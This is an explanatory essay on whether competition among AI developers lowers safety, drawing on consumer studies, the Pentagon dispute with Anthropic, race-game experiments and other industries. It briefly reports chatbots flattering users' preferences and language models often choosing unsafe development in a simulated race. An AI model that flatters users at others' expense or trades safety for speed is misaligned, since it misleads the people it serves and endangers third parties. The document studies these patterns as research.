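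In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that more sycophancy could put users off. They gave 1,500 participants decisions such as how to invest or share money. An ordinary chatbot already gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial preference than against it. When the researchers made it more sycophantic, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. A comparison with 102 other models from 17 companies showed no trend towards more sycophancy.

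These findings are compatible if people like some flattery and existing models already flatter them about as much as they want. Competition for users would then leave models about as sycophantic as they are now.

Sycophancy can also hurt people who aren't using the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann point to earlier evidence that a sycophantic AI can make users less willing to repair a quarrel than an AI designed to challenge them. The other person in the quarrel is also harmed, but can't respond by cancelling a subscription because the user is the customer.

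### What people will pay for

The best available figures on what consumers would pay concern privacy rather than safety. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each user chose six times between hypothetical plans that differed in price and data rules. On average, they valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month, more than any other feature in the experiment.

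Real customers might pay less than they say they would. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) makes a similar point about accuracy, warning that what people say they want from AI may not match what they prefer when they use it. Still, $11.20 is substantial, and suggests that users will pay for protection when a plan states plainly what it protects them from. Zou also finds that nearly everybody worries about privacy, but that those who act on the worry tend to know what their platform does with their data.

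Trust has a limited effect on which assistant people mainly use. Among people who ranked both, 59% considered Anthropic's Claude more trustworthy than ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all users and Claude for 7%. Difficulty switching doesn't seem to explain the gap, since four in five users had tried a second assistant and about 43% used different ones for different tasks. Claude did much better in coding, where it was the main assistant for a third of users, possibly because programmers can often see within minutes whether code works, while people who ask for personal advice may never find out whether it was good.

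### A buyer that wanted fewer restrictions

Large customers can push a developer to remove safeguards. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 26 February 2026) reported that the US defence department would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI made possible.

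According to the statement, the department threatened to drop Anthropic, label it a "supply chain risk", and use emergency production powers to force it to remove the safeguards. The department's spokesman, quoted by Common Dreams, denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. He said the department would not let any company dictate how the department made operational decisions.

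The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic lost its contract the next day and that OpenAI announced a deal that would effectively replace it in classified settings. According to Scientific American, OpenAI, Google and xAI had earlier agreed to loosen their safeguards for the department's unclassified systems. The department could therefore credibly threaten to leave Anthropic.

The courts have since disagreed about how far the Pentagon could go. In August, a district judge blocked its wider measures against Anthropic but let the Pentagon stop buying Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). In September, an appeals court hearing a parallel case voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic. The label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply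 chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026).

The department met all three conditions reasonably well, but for a different kind of safety. As the appeals court noted, Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The department sees these refusals and suffers from them, since it considers a model unreliable if it refuses in the middle of an operation. Mass surveillance, however, would harm people other than the buyer. A well-informed customer with other suppliers can therefore exert strong pressure against a safeguard that protects somebody else.

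Consumers pushed in the other direction. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on 28 February from the day before. Claude's American downloads rose by 37% on the day it lost the contract and by another 51% the day after. Its in-app subscription revenue rose by 28% and 25% on the same two days. Altman then admitted that OpenAI had rushed the announcement. He promised to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*.

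This is the best evidence that buyers sometimes punish a company for harm that would fall mainly on others. The company made a concession within days, but it lost few users. ChatGPT's daily American users fell only 2% from the previous week, and its mobile audience was still about 60 times the size of Claude's. *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market fell from more than 50% at the start of the year to 46.4% by the end of May, but many other things could explain that, including better rival products.

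The case was also unusually easy for consumers to judge. The deal was national news, the objection was simple, and American users could imagine themselves under surveillance. If a developer cut two weeks from testing a model for deception, consumers would be much less likely to notice, and most would not know whether it mattered.

### Harm that customers cannot avoid by switching

Dafoe's distinction between safety for the customer and safety for the world explains much of this pattern. Customers can avoid a chatbot's bad advice by leaving it, but those who move to a more careful developer are still exposed to a catastrophe caused by the careless one.

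Suppose, with invented numbers, that a precaution would lower the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in a million, preventing $10 million of expected harm. A customer who would lose $1 million in the disaster avoids $1 of expected loss. A million such customers would together be willing to pay $1 million for the precaution, a tenth of the expected harm it would prevent. Most would probably pay less, because each gets the same protection if the others pay for it.

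Product safety and public safety overlap. A business does not want its AI agent to break into another company's computers, because the business could face a lawsuit and lose customers. It may therefore pay for an agent that reliably stays within its permissions, and the same training could make the model less dangerous in other settings. This incentive is weaker if the break-in is hard to trace, and it barely applies to a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

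Buyers can therefore make it profitable to build accurate chatbots and dependable agents, but they give developers much less reason to prevent harm to third parties. Even a government, which is supposed to act for the public, may buy to meet the needs of the department that signs the contract.

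## Evidence on whether competition lowers safety

Some researchers have put simulated teams, people and language models into simplified races to test whether competition lowers safety, and others have studied how it affected safety in older industries. They use these methods because nobody can observe how much care the same AI developers would take without rivals. AI developers have also changed their safety policies, in some cases citing their rivals.

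### A simulated race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a race in which teams choose safe or unsafe development in each of many rounds. Safe development costs 1 and moves a team forward at a speed of 1. Unsafe development costs nothing and moves it at a higher speed *s*, which is 1.5 in the main example. The teams share an income of 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000. A team loses everything with probability *p* if it always chooses unsafe development, and with probability *p*/2 if it does so half the time.

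The teams do not calculate their best move. They copy teams that are doing better, so successful strategies spread.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income from each round. Two safe teams split it. Two unsafe teams also split it, but they get it *s* times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − *p*. Both do better by being safe if

1 > *s*(1 − *p*), which is the same as *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

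However, an unsafe team that meets a safe one wins the whole prize. If a team is equally likely to meet either kind of rival, safe development pays only if

1 > 3*s*(1 − *p*), which is the same as *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

At *s* = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%:

| Risk from always being unsafe | Better for the teams as a group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
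| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Han and colleagues conclude that regulating a short race helps only in the middle range. In a long race, the income from each round matters more, and teams that start safe and then copy their rival's last move do well. Safe development can then spread even when all teams would earn more by taking risks. With no inspections, the range where this happens is about 25% to 50% by the paper's formulas, and Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking there.

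These recommendations depend on whose losses count. "Better for the teams" refers only to what the teams earn, and by that measure a regulator would leave a short race alone at a 30% risk of disaster. Han and colleagues also modeled disasters that harm rival teams, and the thresholds for a short race did not change. Counting harm to people outside the race would lower the first threshold, making regulation worthwhile at smaller risks.

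Adding teams widens the middle range, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team that wins. The pattern of competition also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) arranged the teams in networks. The results hardly changed when every team competed with the same number of neighbours, but unsafe development became much less common when a few teams had many connections and most had few. They suggest that regulators might influence a whole industry through a minority of its companies.

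### People in the race

A simulation cannot show whether people would behave like the simulated teams. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online to play a version of the game, and 340 completed it. They played in pairs, with each player representing a company. A safe choice moved a player one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

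Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. Its probability rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. From the second round onwards, participants made these choices:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

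The researchers had predicted in advance that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. They had also expected a person's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not. They added the 10% group after the first results did not match their model.

The payoffs may partly explain why people responded so little to the risk. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safe development expect 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize and expects about 99 points, even at the highest risk level. But two players who are always unsafe expect only about 7 points each at that level, so the payoffs do not explain why people were unsafe more than half the time.

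A rival's last move was a better predictor. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one. The evidence is weaker for the finding in the paper's title, that players who were behind took more risks. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result barely reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.048) and lost it when the analysis left out players' first choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to make another.

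Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, so the results are best treated as hypotheses for another experiment. More importantly, every participant had a rival and competed for the same prize, so the experiment can't show that the race made them act less safely. Testing that would require some participants to play alone or for a smaller prize.

### Language models in the same race

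Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the two-player game to seven language models and compared 60 records of play from each with the human results. The table shows how often six of the models and the human players made unsafe choices in the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
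| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

People also varied much more than most of the models. Pham and colleagues identified eleven common patterns of play, and human players showed all eleven, while the two Claude models almost always followed the same two. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. This was closer to the game-theoretic prediction than people's choices were.

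The models were also very sensitive to instructions. Describing a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious raised the rate of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points in the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way. GPT-5-nano's rate of unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players in the race. It was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. But the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so this is a poor test of how extra competitors affect safety.

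It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time. Language models are therefore poor substitutes for people in such experiments. Still, the spread from 17% to 83% shows that the same competitive incentives can produce very different behaviour depending on the player.

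### What the games build in

In all these games, unsafe development is always faster, and safety work never makes a product better. In the two experiments, unsafe development also earns more in each round, whatever the rival does. The games can show how players respond to a tradeoff between safety and performance, but the tradeoff is built into their rules. Real shortcuts can waste time, as when OpenAI had to withdraw its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days.

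The human experiment also leaves out harm to anyone other than the player taking the risk. A player who suffered a setback lost a few pounds, and the rival lost nothing. People might be more careful if their choices endangered others, or they might care less because someone else would bear the harm. Real companies also have managers, lawyers and regulators to answer to, and they have more than a few minutes to decide.

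### Emissions tests and airlines

Data from other industries avoid some of these problems, because the companies, customers and risks are real. One of the clearest cases of competition causing harm comes from New York State, where private garages test whether cars meet emissions standards. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. After controlling for the area and the car's make, model, age and mileage, they found that each extra facility within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more competitor led a garage to pass roughly one extra car in every hundred that should have failed.

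Customers wanted this leniency. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year, and a garage could earn far more from future repairs than from the test. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could not compete on price. New garages, which had few regular customers, were especially lenient.

Bennett and colleagues have good evidence that competition made garages more lenient, although garages in busy areas might also differ in other ways. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles could not lose customers to a neighbour, and they did not become more lenient when other facilities were nearby. Competition also had little effect on the test results of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

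Research on emissions cheating by carmakers found that stronger competition was associated with more cheating. The research, described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, measured competition by a carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models a buyer could choose.

The record of American airlines is evidence against the claim that competition lowers safety. After 1978, the United States stopped controlling airline fares and routes, and many people feared that price competition would lead airlines to neglect maintenance. Rose (1991) reviewed the research in *Fear of Flying* and found that accident rates kept falling roughly in line with the trend before deregulation. A passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 2.5 million flights in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Accidents that began with equipment failure,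 which poor maintenance would have made more common, fell by 71%.

The risk of death per flight was 1 in 870,000 on 19 new airlines, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established ones. But only three of the new airlines had any passenger deaths, and most studies found that new airlines did not have more accidents overall. Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality*, which studied 35 airlines between 1957 and 1986, found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, particularly among smaller carriers. An increase in an airline's operating margin from 5% to 10% was associated with about 15% fewer fatal accidents the following year. Competition could therefore reduce safety by lowering profits, even if no airline deliberately took risks to attract customers.

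Competition corrupted the garages but not, on the whole, the airlines, because an airline that neglects safety endangers its own customers, and everyone hears about a crash. A lenient garage gives drivers what they want, which is for the car to pass, and the harm falls on people who breathe the car's fumes but don't choose the garage.

Regulation also mattered. The Heritage Foundation's *What Deregulation Has Meant for Airline Safety*, which praises deregulation, notes that the 1978 law left safety rules unchanged, so airlines could now cut fares but still could not skip required maintenance. Around the same time, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tightened its rules for small commuter airlines, and their passenger death rate fell by more than half. Investors penalized accidents only modestly by comparison. In one study that Rose reviews, an airline's shares fell by an average of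 1.3% on the first trading day after a fatal accident.

New York also had a regulator, which carried out nearly 7,000 audits of garages in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. This was not enough to prevent cheating, because mechanics could erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, leaving little for an auditor to find.

AI has features of both industries. Competition may improve what customers can judge for themselves, as it can with airlines. But shortening a test for deception is more like the garages' leniency, because much of the added risk falls on other people. The garages are an even closer parallel for companies that audit AI developers, including the outside auditors planned under the White House Accord. If developers can choose among competing auditors, a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one.

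### What developers have changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tracks and prepares for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI announced an update in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

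Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision. The provision closely follows the argument that restraint achieves less once a rival has released something equally dangerous. Its conditions are stricter than "someone else will do it anyway", but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them. If several companies had similar provisions, one careless release could lower standards at all of them, much as one unsafe choice tended to follow another in the human experiment. The provision shows that OpenAI wanted to be able to respond to a rival, but not that it has lowered any safeguard.

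The Decoder also mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. Competition could well be the reason, but a shorter review is not necessarily worse, because OpenAI now relies partly on automated tests, which can do more in less time. Better evidence would be which tests the company dropped and whether it released models before resolving the problems that the remaining tests found.

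In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a safety commitment and cited competition as a reason. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer quotes the new policy's warning that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

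This is better evidence than the OpenAI provision because a company actually gave up a safety commitment and named its rivals as a reason. But this is the company's own account, and blaming competition is more flattering than saying it was unwilling to bear the burden of keeping a promise. Several other motives could also have contributed.

Investors might have wanted fewer restrictions whether or not Anthropic had rivals, since even a monopoly earns money sooner if it releases sooner. But they did not seem to punish the company for delaying its next model in November.

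A company might also drop a demanding promise because it believed the risk was low. That explanation does not fit Anthropic well, because by September its chief executive was calling for a slower race. More plausibly, the company had come to doubt the promise itself. Semafor reports that the old policy had a single trigger for stopping training and that the new one allows more flexible responses. A developer without competitors might have made that change too. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and improve the rest.

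Firstpost reports that Anthropic explained its decision by citing a lack of effective regulation as well as "heightened competition". If a common rule had required every developer to pause under the same conditions, Anthropic's promise would not have put it at a disadvantage. The decision therefore supports the claim that competition weakens voluntary restraint when there is no such rule, which is narrower than the claim that competition always lowers safety.

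Anthropic's other decisions in 2026 show that competitive pressure had limits. In the week it dropped its commitment to pause, it lost its US defence contract rather than remove safeguards, and it later delayed its next model even though that commitment no longer applied. A company's written commitments may therefore be a poor guide to how careful it will be.

Records of how long developers tested each model, and what they found, would be better evidence. If competition is the main cause of shorter testing, we should expect companies to cut testing most when a rival is about to release a similar model, and to restore it when they have a comfortable lead. If the cause is confidence that the models are safe, the amount of testing should depend more on earlier results than on what rivals are doing. Pressure from investors would be harder to distinguish from competition, because investors also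 watch rivals.

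## Whether AI safety writers have left the premise unexamined

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it gave a reason that AI safety writers had discussed for more than a decade: a developer that stops alone lets less careful ones take the lead. Critics suspect that these writers never asked whether developers had to compete. The strongest version of the charge is that AI safety grew up around Silicon Valley, drew much of its money from technology fortunes, and absorbed a local habit of treating markets as something nobody chose and nobody can stop. On this account, safety writers therefore took competition as given, asked only how to survive it, and found it easier to imagine a benevolent superintelligence than a law that slowed a company down. Because they expected the race to continue regardless, the charge goes, they concluded that careful people should try to win it.

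### Where the charge comes from

The part about markets and nature is the oldest. In *The Californian Ideology*, Barbrook and Cameron (1995) described a mixture of hippie individualism and free-market economics that had spread through magazines such as Wired. They wrote that its believers sought freedom through "submission to the natural laws of technological progress and the free market". Barbrook's *Californian ideology*, another version of the essay, adds that Wired's executive editor considered the market's invisible hand and Darwinian evolution to be the same thing.

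Barbrook and Cameron replied that governments had paid for much of the technology that the believers credited to free markets. IBM built its first programmable digital computer only after the US Defense Department asked for one. France's Minitel network attracted a mass audience because the state telephone company gave away the terminals. Since governments helped to create the industry, it could have taken another form.

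The essay does not discuss AI safety, and the people it criticizes welcomed unrestrained competition. Like them, Alexander and Hendrycks compare competition to evolution, but they dread the result. Barbrook also relied on a competitive premise, writing that the major industrial economies would have to connect their populations to computer networks "if only for competitive reasons". He thought the social consequences were still open, so a writer can accept that rivals exist without accepting the terms on which they compete.

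The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a different accusation. In a 2024 paper, they group seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL and trace them to twentieth-century eugenics. Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarises their argument that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI and that companies use the language of safety to avoid responsibility for harm they are already causing.

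Torres writes in *TESCREAL* that the race "emerged out of" a movement. If so, particular people started it because of what they believed, which is nearly the opposite of calling competition natural. Gebru and Torres accuse safety-minded thinkers of helping to cause the race, a more serious charge than failing to examine it. But the prospect of profit could also have produced a race without any shared ideology, and Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label "TESCREAL" explains anything.

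Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) provide more direct evidence of neglect. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. This supports part of the charge, but they searched two academic databases, which excluded most of the works in dispute. They acknowledge that much of the debate takes place in blogs, books and commentaries. A paper can also ignore corporate power without making any claim about competition.

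### Ten works compared

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues, according to *Superintelligence 28*, that a race might develop if several projects are close to success and the first to succeed would benefit greatly. Bostrom expects collaboration to bring more safety, slower progress and a fairer distribution of the benefits, and he recommends starting it early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most.

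*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, has two endings. According to Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, which dismisses the scenario as speculative science fiction, "Slowdown" ends with safety regulation leading to a beneficial AGI, while "Race" ends with AI dominating the galaxy. The characters believe they will "catastrophically lose to China" if they stop, but the scenario presents this as their opinion.

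The table sorts these two works and eight others by how they treat competition:

| Work | Treatment | What the work does |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Assumes it | Starts with a company that is "racing forward", and labels this an assumption |
| Hendrycks | Assumes it | Asks what competitive pressure selects for, then urges cooperation to end it |
| Alexander | Argues for it | Gives examples of destructive competition and of restraints on it |
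| Carlsmith | Argues for it | Explains why rivals might deploy early, but leaves open how strong the pressure is |
| Aschenbrenner | Argues for it | Warns that a country months behind might never catch up |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Varies it | Considers how collaboration would change a race |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Varies it | Changes the number of developers, their enmity and their information |
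| *AI 2027* | Varies it | Compares a race with a slowdown |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Varies it | Changes the number of developers and their resources |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Varies it | Questions the size of the prize and proposes cooperation instead |

Most of these works argue for the premise or vary it, and the two that assume it do not treat it as a law of nature. The charge is therefore false of the best-known arguments. It may still be true of the wider field, because works famous for discussing races are more likely than others to have examined the premise.

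Race models are still open to a narrower criticism. They vary the number of developers or the size of the prize, but they don't explain who founded the companies, why investors funded them or how the companies influence the rules. Miles Brundage raised this issue in 2015 in his comments on Bostrom's chapter. He called arms races "ubiquitous in our global capitalist economy" and asked for research on how AI development, national security and markets affect one another. He also asked whether AI researchers had reason to publish anything except advances in capability, and whether the field could change that.

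### Critics inside the field

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, made the more damaging criticism that people around her who feared extinction had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing AI down. They were enthusiastic about trying to align a superintelligence despite the huge difficulty, but treated the difficulty of coordinating people as a reason to give up. She suspected that they habitually treated every economic incentive as irresistible and every imperfect regulation as worthless.

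This is the best support for the charge, since it comes from someone who shares the fear of AI. But it is one person's impression, and she allowed that others in a large community might have had different experiences. She also noted that many people from AI safety had gone on to advance AI's capabilities, some by running companies, which gives some support to Gebru and Torres's accusation.

Her main evidence against inevitability is that people often leave valuable technologies undeveloped. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, even though they never explicitly agreed not to. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody seriously tried to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939, eleven years after Alexander Fleming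 noticed its effect.

These cases show that economic value does not guarantee rapid development. They are weaker evidence about AI, which already earns a lot of money and which governments see as a source of military power. Grace also lists nuclear weapons among the technologies people have held back, but the United States and the Soviet Union built thousands of them before agreeing to limits.

Grace also disputes that a racing rival leaves a developer no choice. In one of her models, the rival puts everything into capability and nothing into safety, and a misaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom. A developer that moves from no safety work to full safety work reduces its chance of winning from 50% to zero. Full safety work is still the best choice, because the rival gets half the benefit of it, which makes the winning system halfway to fully safe. The result depends heavily on how much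 of the benefit the rival gets, since a rival that ignored the work would win with an unsafe system. Grace concedes that the model is probably not very good, and uses it to show how easily intuitions about racing can mislead.

"Race" can describe either behaviour or incentives, which causes part of the confusion. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) accepts that developers are moving fast but denies that this is clearly in even their selfish interest. In her analogy, cities compete to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. In an earlier essay in Time, she warned that talk of an arms race encourages researchers and investors to believe they must pursue their own interests.

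In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh considered the dangers of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, including less care over safety and a greater risk of conflict. They acknowledged that some of the rivalry was real, noting that companies were competing for a limited supply of researchers and that China had announced ambitious goals. They also looked for descriptions of AI development that would encourage collaboration. The criticism was not marginal, since the paper shared the best-paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society.

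### The race with China

The charge of leaving the premise unexamined fits some policymakers better than it fits safety writers. Chatham House (2023) listed the idea of a race among states as one of four core assumptions in AI policy that needed challenging. By 2025, the White House had published an AI plan called "Winning the Race", and senior figures in both American parties were warning about falling behind China.

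Arbel and Tokson (2026), two law professors writing on the website Lawfare, argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that this race is neither an accurate description of AI development nor a good goal. Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they doubt that it has a finish line or that the leader can pull away, because discoveries spread. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it revealed little about its methods, but competitors learned that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

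Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making equipment for decades, but these leads depend on factories and practical skills that are hard to copy. They also expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit how far self-improving AI could extend a lead. Much of their case against a lasting victory depends on this forecast.

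They object to racing as a goal because it rewards speed over caution and makes ordinary regulation look like surrender. They would rather the United States aim to lead in safe and reliable AI, and weigh the costs and benefits of regulating it as it does for medicines or cars.

This is a good argument against sacrificing safety for a permanent victory, but a developer that loses customers whenever its model falls behind has a reason to rush even if nobody ever wins for good. Arbel and Tokson expect "normal competitive pressures" to continue without the race against China, and think developers would then take time for testing, if only to avoid liability. They therefore take for granted that commercial competition would be fairly harmless, whereas Carlsmith leaves open whether markets, courts and regulators can make it so.

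### How belief in a race can start one

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes how talk of a race could produce a real one:

1. AI companies and investors tell American officials that whoever leads in AI will gain a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage.
2. Officials support American developers and restrict China's access to advanced chips.
3. Chinese leaders hear the same message. If they believe it, they have reason to spend more, steal models or disrupt the supply of chips to their rivals.
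4. Americans see this response as proof that they were right, and speed up again.

Arbel and Tokson call a belief that makes itself true a "hyperstition". The result is a security dilemma, in which each country's defensive measures look threatening to the other. Werner shares the fear behind the race, since she believes that AI is too powerful to let rivals take the lead, but she still thinks the rhetoric makes the race worse.

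A change in belief can start a race only under some payoffs. In the earlier stag hunt, a developer would hold back only if it was more than 75% sure that its rival would too, so a speech that lowers its confidence from 80% to 70% can start a race without changing any payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same speech would make no difference. Beliefs about the prize also matter, because if both sides wrongly think that racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, they will behave as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

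The American missile build-up of the late 1950s shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can drive an arms race. To show that this has happened with AI, researchers would need evidence that Chinese investment rose after American declarations of a race, and that Chinese officials gave those declarations as a reason. They would also have to rule out other causes, such as expected profits. It would help to know whether investment slowed when leaders softened their language.

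The evidence on timing is mixed. In May 2024, China announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry, after American companies had begun to describe AI as a contest between nations. But Werner notes that this was the third round of such investment in a decade, and CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) reports that in 2017 China had already set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. American export controls had also given China a reason to make its own chips, regardless of any talk of a race.

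There is better evidence that the belief has spread in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, describes companies promoting it in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Officials have used it to justify taking risks. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But politicians who already opposed regulation may just find China a convenient argument. Cases of officials changing their position after hearing about the race would be more convincing.

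### The case for taking rivals as given

Even if belief helped start the race, developers now face rivals that are racing. Grace reports how her friends defend joining in. They argue that if others will build powerful AI anyway, and their own side is a little more careful or has slightly better values, then even a small chance of surviving makes it worth trying to win. She also reports Alexander's worry that a campaign to slow AI would mostly slow the United States and the most careful companies.

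One can take a rival's behaviour as fixed without thinking it natural. A company deciding how long to test next month's model cannot change Chinese policy by then, so it has to take that policy as given. A government planning for the next ten years has more opportunity to influence that policy, so treating it as fixed can be a mistake.

Showing that competition could change is also easier than finding someone able to change it in time. Learning that people created the race does not give a developer the authority that Sweden's government had over its power stations. Even *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, a forum post that uses past cases of restraint to argue that building AGI is a choice, expresses doubt that pausing all frontier development is feasible.

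Whether this justifies neglecting attempts to slow the race depends on their chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign for a common rule has a 10% chance of succeeding and would cut the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 10%, while the same effort spent on technical safety would certainly cut it to 48%. The campaign would probably fail, but it would reduce the risk by four percentage points on average, compared with two for the technical work. If the campaign had only a 2% chance of success, its average reduction would be 0.8 points, and the technical work would be the better choice. Grace complains that people around her rejected such campaigns without making this comparison.

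Some preparations for a race can also make one more likely. If a government publicly promises to win, its rivals have a reason not to negotiate. Protecting its developers' models from theft need not alarm anyone, and would leave the government better prepared if talks failed.
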